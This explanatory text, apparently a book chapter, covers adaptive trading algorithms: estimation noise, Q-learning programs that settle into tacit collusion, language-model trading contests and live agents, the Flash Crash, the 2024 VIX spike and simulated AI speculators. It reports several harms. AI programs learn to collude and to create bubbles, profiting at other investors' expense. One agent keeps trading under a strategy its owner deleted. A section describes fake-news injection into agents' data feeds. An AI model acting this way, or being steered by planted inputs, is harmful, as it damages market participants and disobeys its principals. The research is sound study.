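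A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 loses money on about 47.5 percent of days, compared with 50 percent for a worthless one. A program that adjusts itself after each day's profit therefore responds almost entirely to noise. Moving money to whichever strategy did best last year is also risky, because the best of twenty worthless strategies with independent returns will on average have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 after a year.

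### Scaling positions to volatility

Volatility takes much less time to estimate than average return. Many strategies use it to keep their risk steady:

position = target risk / estimated volatility

If daily returns follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from n days has a relative error of about √(2/n). Volatility is the square root of variance, so its relative error is about half that, or 1/√(2n). Noise alone therefore moves the position by about 16 percent with a 20-day window and about 9 percent with a 60-day window. Real returns include more extreme days than a bell curve does, so the true errors are larger. Even so, 60 days of returns give a usable estimate of volatility, while a Sharpe ratio estimated from them has a typical error of 2.

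The noise also causes trading. Each day one return enters the window and another leaves, which changes the estimated volatility by an average fraction of 0.64 divided by the window length in days, even when the true volatility is constant. With a 20-day window, the resulting trading is 3.2 percent of the position a day, or about eight times the position in a year. With a 60-day window, it is 2.7 times the position in a year.

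Suppose a position of $1 million has a volatility of 10 percent a year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, so it earns $50,000 a year on average. If trading costs 0.1 percent of the value traded, using the 20-day window wastes about $8,000 of that, and using the 60-day window wastes about $2,700. The trader can avoid much of this trading by leaving the position alone until the target has moved by, say, 20 percent. But this rule also ignores real changes below that size, as a controller's dead zone does.

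The short window is better when volatility really changes. If volatility doubles, the position should halve. Ten days later, the position is still about 26 percent too large with a 20-day window and 63 percent too large with a 60-day window.

### How one unlucky loss can stop learning

Some trading programs learn directly which orders make money. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and comes to prefer the actions that paid best. Q-learning, a simple version, keeps a table with a value for every action in every market state. The value estimates the profit from taking that action now, plus the later profits it leads to. After each trade,

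new value = old value + adaptation rate × (profit + discount × best value in the next state − old value)

where the discount makes later profits count for less. This is the basic update again, with one important restriction: only the action that the program took gets a new value. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally a random one to explore the alternatives.

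Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two such programs into a simulated market. Each period ran as follows:

1. Both programs learned what a short-lived asset would be worth at the end of the period, and each chose one of 15 order sizes.
2. Noise traders placed random orders unrelated to that value.
3. A market maker saw only the total of these orders and set the price, which rose with the total.
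4. A further group of investors, who ignored news about the asset, bought if the price was below its usual level and sold if it was above.
5. Each program earned its order multiplied by the difference between value and price, and then updated its table.

Large orders push the price toward the asset's value, which leaves less profit for both programs. They would earn the most together if both ordered less, as a cartel would, but each could then gain at the other's expense by ordering more. Competition should therefore lead them to place large orders.

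Noise can prevent this. Ignoring later profits, suppose a cautious order earns 10 on average, an aggressive one earns 11, and a program's table contains those values. Then the noise traders happen to buy at the same time, the price jumps, and the aggressive order loses 20. At an adaptation rate of 0.1, its value in the table drops to 7.9. The program switches to the cautious order, and the 7.9 never changes because the program no longer places the aggressive one.

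An equally lucky result, a profit of 42, would raise the value to 14.1. The program would then keep placing the aggressive order, and ordinary results would bring the value back toward 11. The program therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Random exploration could correct the underestimates too, but in the simulations it fades to almost nothing. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same loss would lower the value only to 10.69, and the program would keep placing the aggressive order.

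Aggressive orders have the most variable profits, so they are the most likely to produce this kind of loss. Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning. Both programs end up trading cautiously and earning more than they would if they competed, though neither has inferred that caution is more profitable.

### Profits and prices at different adaptation rates

Dou and colleagues score profits on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). They ran 1,000 sessions per setting, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods. The noise traders' orders were negligible in the low-noise market and typically about three-quarters the size of one program's order in the high-noise market.

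The table also gives the extra mispricing, meaning how much further the average price lies from the asset's value than it would under competition. These figures come from the model's formulas and assume that both programs shrink their orders in the same proportion. A perfect cartel would raise mispricing by 50 percent.

| Rate of both programs | Profit score, low noise | Extra mispricing | Profit score, high noise | Extra mispricing |
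|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 11% | 0.1–0.2 | 3–5% |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 23% | 0.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 8% | 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 8% | 0.8 | 28% |

In the high-noise market, slow adaptation nearly restores competition because any single loss has little effect on what the models learn. This pattern is absent from the low-noise column because a different mechanism operates there.

A firm that adapts quickly in the noisy market does well only while its rival also adapts quickly. When one program used an adaptation rate of 0.001 and the other used 0.1, the slower one scored 1.2 and the faster one scored 0.1. Each firm therefore has a reason to slow down, although both lose if both slow down. Dou and his co-authors also let the programs learn their own adaptation rates, and found that the programs could settle on high rates.

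A small trader can avoid over-pruning. If its orders hardly affect the price, it can use market records to calculate what the aggressive order would have earned, and update its estimate of that order's value as well. A large trader can't do this reliably because its aggressive order would have changed the price.

### Price triggers and the dispute over collusion

In the low-noise market, the programs earned about 10 percent more than they would have in competition by reacting to each other through the price. They placed cautious orders as long as the previous price was close to normal for the asset's value. After a large deviation, both traded aggressively for about two periods, which cut their profits, and then returned to caution. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The risk of a costly period of competition discourages each trader from ordering more.

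Two tests distinguish this mechanism from over-pruning. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the profit score in the low-noise market fell to zero. They also forced one program to trade aggressively for one period. In the low-noise market, both programs traded aggressively in the next period, but in the high-noise market the other program did not react. Price triggers also require many investors who ignore news. When there were few such investors, over-pruning was the cause at every noise level.

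*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a later audit, casts doubt on the idea of punishment. It examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs that set shop prices, and none of its five tests found a punishment mechanism. In nine pairs out of ten, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their return after a deviation was not evidence of retaliation. The audit covers a different market, with no noise traders. The removal test shows that the trading programs needed the previous price to keep their profits high, but it doesn't show whether the threat of punishment restrained them.

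In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and Dou and his co-authors deny any agreement, communication or intent in their abstract. They instead define collusion by behaviour, as earning profits above the competitive level when each trader could gain by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is strongest against over-pruning, a learning error that happens to benefit both programs. Other market participants still lose money, however. In the high-noise market, each program gained about 54 per period, while the investors who ignored news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

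The simulated market is far more stable than a real one. Its rules stayed the same throughout each session, and sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second during New York trading hours, that would take between three and about 8,500 years.

The results may also depend on which kinds of model are trading. In a pricing game, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but a language model paired with a Q-learning program did not. Noise made little difference among the reasoning models in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), whose profit score was 0.44 without noise and between 0.45 and 0.48 when demand varied randomly by 15 to 50 percent. The effect of noise on Q-learning programs may therefore not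 carry over to other kinds of model.

### Adjusting a model before each trade

A model can also adapt to a forecast instead of waiting for its own results. *Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) tested this with five reinforcement-learning programs that divided money among 28 large US shares or 22 currencies. Before each day's decision, a separate model forecast prices for the next 50 days. The method added typical errors to that forecast to create several versions, then adjusted the program's weights to raise the profit predicted across them, with a penalty for bad outcomes. The program then made one trade and kept the adjusted weights for the next day.

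Go and his co-authors compared each program with a frozen copy in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Adaptation raised the total return in 28 of 30 comparisons and the Sharpe ratio in 27. On shares, the adapted programs had average Sharpe ratios between 1.22 and 1.55, compared with 1.18 for buying and holding, so they did not merely improve on weak frozen copies. Their largest falls from a peak were deeper on shares but smaller on currencies.

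The 30 comparisons are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones would be, because all five programs traded the same assets in the same years. The average gain in the Sharpe ratio was 0.38 on shares and 0.22 on currencies, both smaller than the typical error of 0.58 in a ratio measured over three years. Comparing each program with its own copy removes some of that error, since both faced the same prices.

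Go and colleagues then varied the quality of the forecasts, measured by R², the fraction of price variation that a forecast explains beyond a simple average of past changes. They set R² exactly by mixing real future prices into the forecasts, so this is a diagnostic test, and no trader could use such forecasts. The table shows the results for one program trading shares in 2025.

| Forecast quality, R² | Sharpe ratio |
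|---|---|
| Frozen copy, no forecast | 1.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.025 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.69 |

With the two weakest forecasts, adapting was worse than doing nothing. Go and his co-authors note that real forecasts of monthly returns often have an R² below 0.01, although the forecasts in their main test performed about as well as those with an R² of 0.025.

The step size matters for the same reason. Larger updates helped when forecasts were informative and hurt when forecasts were weak, as with shares in 2024. No single step size was best in every market and year. The test also assumes that the program's trades do not move prices, so it excludes the effect of trades on feedback that made learning difficult in Dou's market.

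### Rolling re-estimation and slower learning

Many adaptive strategies re-estimate their settings from a rolling window of recent data and then trade as if the estimates were exact. Chen and colleagues warn that this can magnify estimation errors. In their model, the best holding is proportional to the estimated Sharpe ratio divided by volatility. If an asset's true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, a one-year window gives a negative estimate about 31 percent of the time. When that happens, the strategy bets against a profitable asset.

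Their alternative is a filter that uses all the data since the start and keeps track of its remaining uncertainty:

variance after t years = R / (1 + R × t)

where R is the variance at the start. If the initial typical error is 0.5, R is 0.25, and the error falls to 0.35 after four years and 0.25 after twelve. A one-year window has an error of 1 however long it runs. But the filter assumes that the true ratio never changes. If the ratio did change after twelve years, the filter would close only about 6 percent of the gap in the following year, while the one-year window would have replaced all its old data.

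Chen and his co-authors used this filter in a trading method that also learns from its investment results and does less random experimentation as uncertainty shrinks. In simulations and on market data, the method gave better risk-adjusted results and learned more steadily than rolling re-estimation. The two methods differ in more than learning speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning slowly.

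### Contests between language-model traders

Language models now trade as agents that read prices and news and place orders. Their weights usually stay fixed, but some agents write notes about past trades and read them before later decisions, so the notes influence those decisions as settings would.

Testing trading models on old data is difficult because today's models already contain information about how past markets, such as that of March 2020, turned out (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Live contests avoid this problem but tend to be short. In Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 each. Final balances ranged from $12,231 for Qwen3 MAX to $4,126 for GPT-5, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The contest lasted just over a fortnight (Protos, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t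 trade crypto*). In two weeks, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10 to reach t = 2. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of skill, although losing more than half the money so quickly shows that several models took very large risks.

Longer contests have the same weakness. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days. If none of the models had any trading skill and their returns were independent, the best would still have had a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 4 by chance. Differences in behaviour are easier to detect than differences in skill. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs live and found that the design, such as whether an agent kept a memory, affected results more than the choice of language model.

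Newer models have not solved the problem of learning from short records. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on developing stock-picking strategies for the Chinese market. The models could test ideas repeatedly on 2022 and 2023 data, then each had to choose one strategy to run unchanged in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model's strategy beat an equal investment in every share. One possible reason is that repeated testing on two years of data favours lucky strategies, since a two-year Sharpe ratio has a typical error of 0.7.

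### Six months of live agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of such agents. It covers two systems run by one laboratory. In the first, 3,505 agents traded real money in small cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median agent ended with 49 percent of its starting value, after fees of 2.3 percent per trade. In the second, several hundred agents traded from June to August, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. By late July, they had lost a total of $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

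The second group's largest fault was a failure to adapt. Barton and his co-authors sorted 6,400 positions into six bands by recent volatility, which was 5.7 times higher in the most volatile band than in the calmest. Median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was 5 in every band. Reducing leverage in proportion to volatility would have cut it to about 0.9 in the most volatile band. Forced closures of losing positions rose from 0.7 percent in the calmest band to 4.3 percent in the most volatile.

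Adapting through notes looked less useful, since agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less (correlation −0.20). Losses may have led agents to write more, so the correlation does not prove that the notes did harm. But some notes clearly misled agents. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later.

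A fixed rule for when to sell did better than the agents' own decisions. Barton and colleagues recalculated the results of past trades with an automatic exit at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain. This improved the result by an average of 0.39 percent per position, mostly by preventing very large losses. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the positions profitable overall.

Their record also shows how easily noise can be mistaken for a difference between models. Agents with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart, and starting the same agent 15 minutes earlier or later changed one result from a loss of $88 to a gain of $21. Trades opened on the same day are affected by the same market moves, so treating them as independent made error bars about 2.5 times too narrow. This means 6,400 positions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

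That correction weakens one of the paper's comparisons. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41 percent of 353 completed trades, compared with 50 percent for ordinary traders on the same exchange. The nine-point gap looks conclusive with the uncorrected standard error of 2.6 percentage points on the agents' figure, but if the error is 2.5 times larger, the gap is only about 1.4 times the error.

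### False information in the data feed

Attackers can plant errors in a news feed to push the model in one direction. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave a trading agent invented news while leaving the prices unchanged. The agent overreacted to the false crises and breakthroughs, and its lead over the market benchmark shrank and never fully recovered.

Small amounts of false information can lower a trading model's returns. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews an experiment in which altering headlines on a single day lowered annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case. In another experiment it reviews, 69 percent of the fake news items reached the agent's decision, but only 27 percent changed the trade.

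The effect also depends on what the agent was about to do. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a false set of market indicators succeeded 91 percent of the time when the agent was about to hold its position, and 12 percent of the time when it was about to buy. Testing only one of these situations would give a badly wrong estimate of the risk. Many agents reading the same feed could also trade in the same direction at once, which could move the market.

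### How often firms update live models

Trading firms disclose little about how often they re-estimate their live models. In 2026 slides for the European Central Bank, Itay Goldstein cites the lack of data as a reason to study trading algorithms by simulation. Dou and his co-authors mention that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but that approval doesn't show how often trading firms change their own models.

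Research schedules are a poor guide to how often live trading models are updated. Go and his co-authors retrained their programs once a year and adjusted them daily, but they chose that schedule for an experiment. Trading frequency is no guide either, since the agents in Barton's first system made a decision about every five minutes using a language model whose weights never changed.

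## Trading algorithms that move the market signals they follow

A trading program with fixed settings can destabilize a market if its orders alter the signal that determines its next orders. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

### The Flash Crash

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. According to their summary, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces in edited form, the European debt crisis had already put the market under strain. Much of the trouble centred on E-Mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., the value of outstanding buy orders for these contracts had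 fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set the program to target sales equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very fast and rarely hold a position for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They then reduced their holdings by reselling contracts, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, and the program responded by selling faster.

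| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini price falls about 3 percent. High-frequency traders trade nearly 140,000 contracts but reduce their holdings by only about 2,000 |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
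| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |

Just before the pause, orders to buy E-Mini contracts were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The program sold more when volume was heavy, on the assumption that the market could absorb it, but much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, who kept few of the contracts they bought. These traders accounted for about a third of trading between 2:41 and 2:44, and about half in the last seconds before the pause.

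The program reacted to feedback with a fixed rule. Its 9 percent rate never changed, so it had no adaptation loop that could go wrong. But it influenced its own feedback, because its sales raised the volume that determined its next sales.

### How the program's sales fed back

A simplified version of the loop shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each contract the program sells adds k contracts to the next minute's volume, counting the resales that follow. Then

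next minute's sales = 0.09 × (other volume + k × this minute's sales)

The loop gain is 0.09k. If it is below 1, sales settle at

0.09 × other volume / (1 − 0.09k)

At k = 8, the loop gain is 0.72, and the program sells about 3.6 times as much per minute as it would without the feedback. If k is above 11.1, the loop gain exceeds 1 and sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The table assumes that other volume is 20,000 contracts a minute.

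| k | Loop gain | Sales in the first minute | Sales in the fifth minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1,800 | 1,978 | 38 minutes |
| 4 | 0.36 | 1,800 | 2,795 | 27 minutes |
| 8 | 0.72 | 1,800 | 5,185 | 14 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1,800 | 10,560 | 8 minutes |

Selling less than 9 percent of volume would have reduced both the initial sales and the feedback, because the percentage is part of the loop gain. At k = 8, a program that sold 4.5 percent of volume would settle at about 1,400 contracts a minute instead of 6,400. By contrast, in the trading program whose quotes other traders copied, a lower adaptation rate slowed the runaway setting but could not stop it.

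The true value of k is unknown. Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders traded about 70 contracts for each one they cut from their holdings, but some of that trading would have happened without the program. k probably also changed from minute to minute as buyers withdrew.

### Rival explanations of the crash

The regulators' staff concluded that the large sale, combined with the reactions of other automated traders, set off the fall in E-Mini prices. Their figures give some support to this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions, including the fund, sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, slightly more than the 30,000 gap between sales and purchases. Within the previous year, the same fund company had made another very large sale, using manual trading and algorithms that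 took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

Other figures suggest that the program was less decisive in the market's fall. After the pause, it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before. Prices rose during those minutes because buyers had returned, so selling at that speed did not always make the market fall.

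In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly blames bad timing rather than a systemic fault, because the trader did not know how little the market could absorb. The E-Mini had lost more than half its buy orders before the sale began, which fits this view. But bad timing does not explain the collapse in individual shares, which came at about 2:45, just as E-Mini prices were about to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused automatically after large price moves. When these systems paused at the same time, some firms withdrew from the market entirely.

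Orders to sell at any price, including stop-loss orders from small investors, were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from where they had been a few minutes earlier. The safeguard was sensible for a single firm but did harm when many firms used it at once.

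High-frequency traders, whom some critics blamed for the fall, raised the volume that the program followed by rapidly reselling contracts. Their net sales of about 2,000 contracts in the four minutes of steep decline were too small to explain the fall on their own. The regulators' staff concluded that delays in market data were not the main cause.

Another explanation emerged in 2015, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao had placed large sell orders of this kind in E-Mini futures on 6 May, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. His plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had used similar methods on many days when the market did not crash.

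The records cannot show exactly what would have happened without the fund's program or Sarao's orders. A replay of the day with either removed would be an open-loop test, in which the other traders would still make the trades they made in response to the real events.

### The VIX spike of August 2024

A market signal can also mislead programs because of how an exchange calculates it. On 5 August 2024, the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, rose from about 24 to almost 66 before the stock market opened. It had previously reached that level only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. By the end of the day, it had fallen to about 39.

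Cboe, the exchange company that owns the VIX, calculates it from the prices of S&P 500 options. Many of these are put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike. A put with a strike far below the current index pays out only after a severe fall, so it is normally cheap and rarely traded. For each option, Cboe uses the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept, even if the option doesn't trade.

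*Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a study by Todorov and Vilkov (2024) for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), explains why this matters when trading is thin. Suppose dealers will buy an option for 5 cents and sell it for 15, so the midpoint is 10. If both prices rise by 5 cents, the midpoint rises to 15. But if dealers fear a rush of buyers, they may raise the price they pay to 10 cents and the price they charge to 30, which doubles the midpoint to 20.

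Puts with low strikes also have an unusually large weight. Each option contributes to the squared value of the index in proportion to

midpoint × gap between neighbouring strikes / strike²

so an option with half the strike of another counts four times as much for the same midpoint and gap. On 5 August, the gap between buying and selling prices for some of these puts exceeded 80 percent of the midpoint, compared with about 25 percent on other days. Todorov and Vilkov attribute about 86 percent of the spike to puts with strikes below the current index. Volume in these puts before the market opened was not much higher than usual, so most of the change came from quotes and not from trades.

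Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had suggested another cause. The number of options included in the VIX depends on which ones have active quotes, and extra options with very low strikes might have inflated the index. The SEC staff working paper *Demystify the Surge in VIX* (Li and Askanazi, 2025) tested this by recalculating the index from recorded quotes. The lowest strike in the calculation had fallen from around 2,700 on the previous trading day to as low as 1,400, but leaving out all strikes below 2,800 lowered the index by at most 6 points.

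The higher midpoints mattered far more. The midpoint of one put with a strike of 3,500 rose from $0.70 on 2 August to $50.25 at 8:37 a.m. on 5 August, near the VIX's peak. The two studies therefore agree on the main cause, although Li and Askanazi could not fully reproduce the published index for a period around 5 a.m.

Their work also shows how a noise filter can delay information in one direction. When dealers briefly withdrew their offers to buy some options, those options dropped out of the calculation and the index appeared to plunge. Before the market opens, Cboe's filter holds back sudden falls of 0.5 points or more for up to five minutes but publishes rises immediately. In Li and Askanazi's reconstruction, the unfiltered index was more than 0.5 points below the filter's reference value 262 times that morning. The filter removed many false falls, but it would also have delayed a real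 one.

### Cboe's defence

Cboe argued that the spike was a reasonable response to that morning's market losses. Japanese shares had fallen 12 percent, and S&P 500 futures were down 4.5 percent at the worst point. Mandy Xu, who leads Cboe's derivatives research, told Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s fear gauge spike ‘isn’t that surprising’ in panicked market* (2024) that the drop in futures corresponded to an annualized volatility of 70 percent.

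Her calculation scales the daily move up to a year, and 4.5 × √252 is about 71. But the VIX measures expected volatility over 30 days, so a value of 66 corresponds to typical daily moves of about 4.2 percent for a month. One day at 4.5 percent followed by twenty at 1 percent would give only about 22. That is probably too low, since large moves tend to follow large moves, but a single bad morning does not by itself justify 66.

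Futures on the VIX rose by only about 5 points that morning and were up to 32 points below the index. This gap is weaker evidence of an error than it may seem, because a VIX future is a bet on the level of the index at a later date, and its price should stay lower if traders expect a spike to pass quickly. Xu called the episode "purely a liquidity event" and expected volatility to fall once investors finished reducing their positions.

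Cboe also defended the method. Rob Hocking, its head of product innovation, said in Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms* that quotes are the best available evidence when there are no trades, because dealers have committed to trade at those prices. His colleague John Hiatt said a different weighting would make VIX futures and options harder to trade. Both points are compatible with the BIS and SEC findings. The VIX accurately reflected dealers' quotes, but those quotes rose partly because dealers were charging more to take risk in a thin market. A program that treated the index purely as an estimate of future share-price swings would have overestimated those swings.

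### Programs that may have sold in response

How much such a program would have sold depends on its signal. A fund that keeps its position inversely proportional to expected volatility would have sold 64 percent of its shares if it followed the VIX directly as it rose from 24 to 66. If it followed the futures, which rose from roughly 29 to 34, it would have sold about 15 percent. If it used only the VIX's closing value of 39 and an adaptation rate of 0.1, its estimate would have risen to 25.5 and it would have sold about 6 percent.

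These sales could lower share prices, raise volatility and cause further sales. Todorov and Vilkov warn that the VIX can affect trading decisions and margins, the deposits traders must keep against possible losses. But neither their study nor Li and Askanazi's measures how many shares volatility-based programs sold that day. Xu says a wave of investors reducing positions funded with borrowed money triggered the spike, but her account doesn't separate those who sold because the VIX rose from those who sold because of losses in Japan.

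Researchers know more about some trades in options and VIX futures. Rocky Fishman, who runs a derivatives research firm, suspected "dispersion trades", which usually bet that single shares will swing more than the index. Closing them would require buying large amounts of S&P 500 options, but Todorov and Vilkov found no sign of such buying before the market opened. They also found that dealers' hedging probably dampened the market's swings, because dealers' positions led them to buy when the index fell and sell when it rose.

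Exchange-traded funds that bet on the VIX contributed to the spike of 5 February 2018, though they played little part in 2024. Suppose a fund with $1 billion in assets promises investors the opposite of each day's percentage change in VIX futures, so it holds a $1 billion bet against them. If the futures rise by 10 percent, the fund loses $100 million and has $900 million left. Its bet is now worth $1.1 billion, so it has to buy $200 million of futures to make the bet match its assets again. If those purchases raised the price by another 10 percent, the loop gain would be about 1. Such a fund follows a fixed rule, as the Flash Crash program did.

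### Investors who learn from price growth

Feedback can be stronger when investors also learn from the prices they influence. *Stock Market Volatility and Learning* (Klaus Adam, Albert Marcet and Juan Pablo Nicolini, 2016) models investors who estimate future price growth from past growth. When prices rise faster than expected, these investors raise their forecasts and are willing to pay more, which makes prices rise further.

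A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose a share pays a constant dividend of $1 a year, and investors value next year's money at 95 percent of this year's. If they expect the price to grow by a fraction g, they will pay

price = 0.95 × [(1 + g) × price + 1]

which gives

price = 0.95 / (0.05 − 0.95g)

The price is $19 with no expected growth, $23.46 with expected growth of 1 percent a year, and $30.65 with 2 percent. After each year, investors apply the basic update to g, using that year's price growth as the signal. The table shows what happens if a rumour raises expected growth from zero to 0.5 percent in year 1 and the dividend never changes.

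| Year | Price at rate 0.01 | Price at rate 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $19.0 | $19.0 |
| 1 | $21.0 | $21.0 |
| 5 | $21.5 | $28.4 |
| 10 | $21.3 | $33.8 |
| 15 | $21.1 | $22.2 |
| 22 | $20.9 | $16.7 |

At the higher rate, the price climbs for ten years because each rise appears to confirm the last forecast. The boom ends without any bad news, when actual growth falls below the roughly 2.3 percent that investors have come to expect and they lower their forecasts. The price then falls, which lowers forecasts again, and the price drops below its starting value.

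Multiplying a small change in expected growth by the price-dividend ratio, here 19, gives the percentage change in price. The adaptation rate determines how much of this enters the next forecast, so the loop gain is roughly 19 × adaptation rate. At a rate of 0.04 the gain is 0.76, and above about 0.053 even small swings would grow. The gain also rises as shares become more expensive relative to their dividends, so a boom strengthens the feedback that drives it. In this example, the formula gives no finite price once expected growth reaches about 5.3 percent, so a full model needs a limit on forecasts. Adam and his co-authors impose one, much as projection caps a controller's setting.

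The full model reproduces several features of US share prices, including large swings in returns and long periods of high or low prices relative to dividends. It passes a formal test of fit only when the test leaves out the equity premium, the extra return that shares have earned over safe investments. The evidence that learning amplifies price swings is indirect, because other mechanisms, such as changes in investors' willingness to take risks, could produce similar patterns. The model also describes investors in general, not trading algorithms.

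### AI speculators that create bubbles

Traders can exploit investors who follow rising prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, examines whether AI programs can learn to do this. The researchers' earlier Q-learning programs only reacted to past results. The newer ones also plan, predicting how a trade now will change the conditions they face later.

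The simulated market contains a few such speculators, who know what an asset is worth, and investors who buy after prices rise. It also has arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against mispricing. As *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes, when the asset's value rose, the speculators bought together and pushed the price above the new value. The investors who buy after prices rise then bought, and the speculators sold to them before the price fell back.

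For example, suppose a share's value rises from $100 to $105. The speculators buy at an average of $103, trend-following investors push the price to $112, and the speculators sell at an average of $109. They earn $6 a share instead of the $2 they would have made by selling at $105. Investors who bought from them at $109 lose $4 a share.

The programs learned this without communicating or being told to manipulate prices. Simple Q-learning programs, which cannot plan in this way, did not produce the same pattern. Planning programs can therefore learn to create a bubble and profit from its collapse, at least in a market with traders they can exploit.

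Goldstein argues that such results are credible for real markets because programs, unlike people in a laboratory, do not act differently when they are in an experiment. That removes one doubt, but the most important is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. In a real market, trend-followers may change strategy after losses, better-funded arbitrageurs may sell into the bubble sooner, and new competitors may arrive before the speculators have learned to coordinate. Researchers also cannot yet check for the pattern in market records because they lack data on which traders use which algorithms.

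### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England has warned about similar behaviour since at least 2024, when Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called *Monsters in the deep?*. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he said that neural networks might learn the value of amplifying a shock from outside the market. The planning simulations support the idea that programs can learn to amplify price moves, but they are not evidence that any trading firm's program has done so.

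In *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) focuses on a simpler danger, that many AI agents could respond to the same trigger in similar ways and make a market fall much worse. This could happen even if no agent malfunctioned or learned to manipulate the market.

Tests of single agents could miss the problem. Suppose a 1 percent price fall makes one fund's agent sell enough to lower the price by another 0.04 percent. Its loop gain is 0.04, so acting alone it turns the 1 percent fall into about 1.04 percent. If 20 funds have agents that react identically, their combined loop gain is 0.8, and the same fall becomes 5 percent. With 25 such funds, the loop gain reaches 1. If only 10 of the 20 react to the same signal, the fall is about 1.7 percent, so variety among agents matters as much as how cautious each one is.

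Breeden presents this as a future risk. She says trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents. Its summary links this difficulty to cyber and operational risks and does not identify a market crash that trading agents caused.

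Survey results also suggest that highly autonomous agents are still rare in British finance. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80 percent used agents to support human-controlled decisions, 46 percent used agents that could act within set limits, and only 2 percent used agents with broad autonomy. These percentages count financial firms of many kinds, so they do not measure the agents' share of trading, and a single large firm could affect a market more than dozens of small ones.

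The Bank is now looking for its own evidence through Project Logos, in which it works with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's central bank on simulated markets where language-model agents manage portfolios. The project aims to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden says it can also be used to explore whether authorities need a way to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a crash. To apply the findings to real markets, the Bank would also need to know how many firms use agents with those features and how much they trade.

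## Self-driving vehicles: noisy measurements, speed control and car-following

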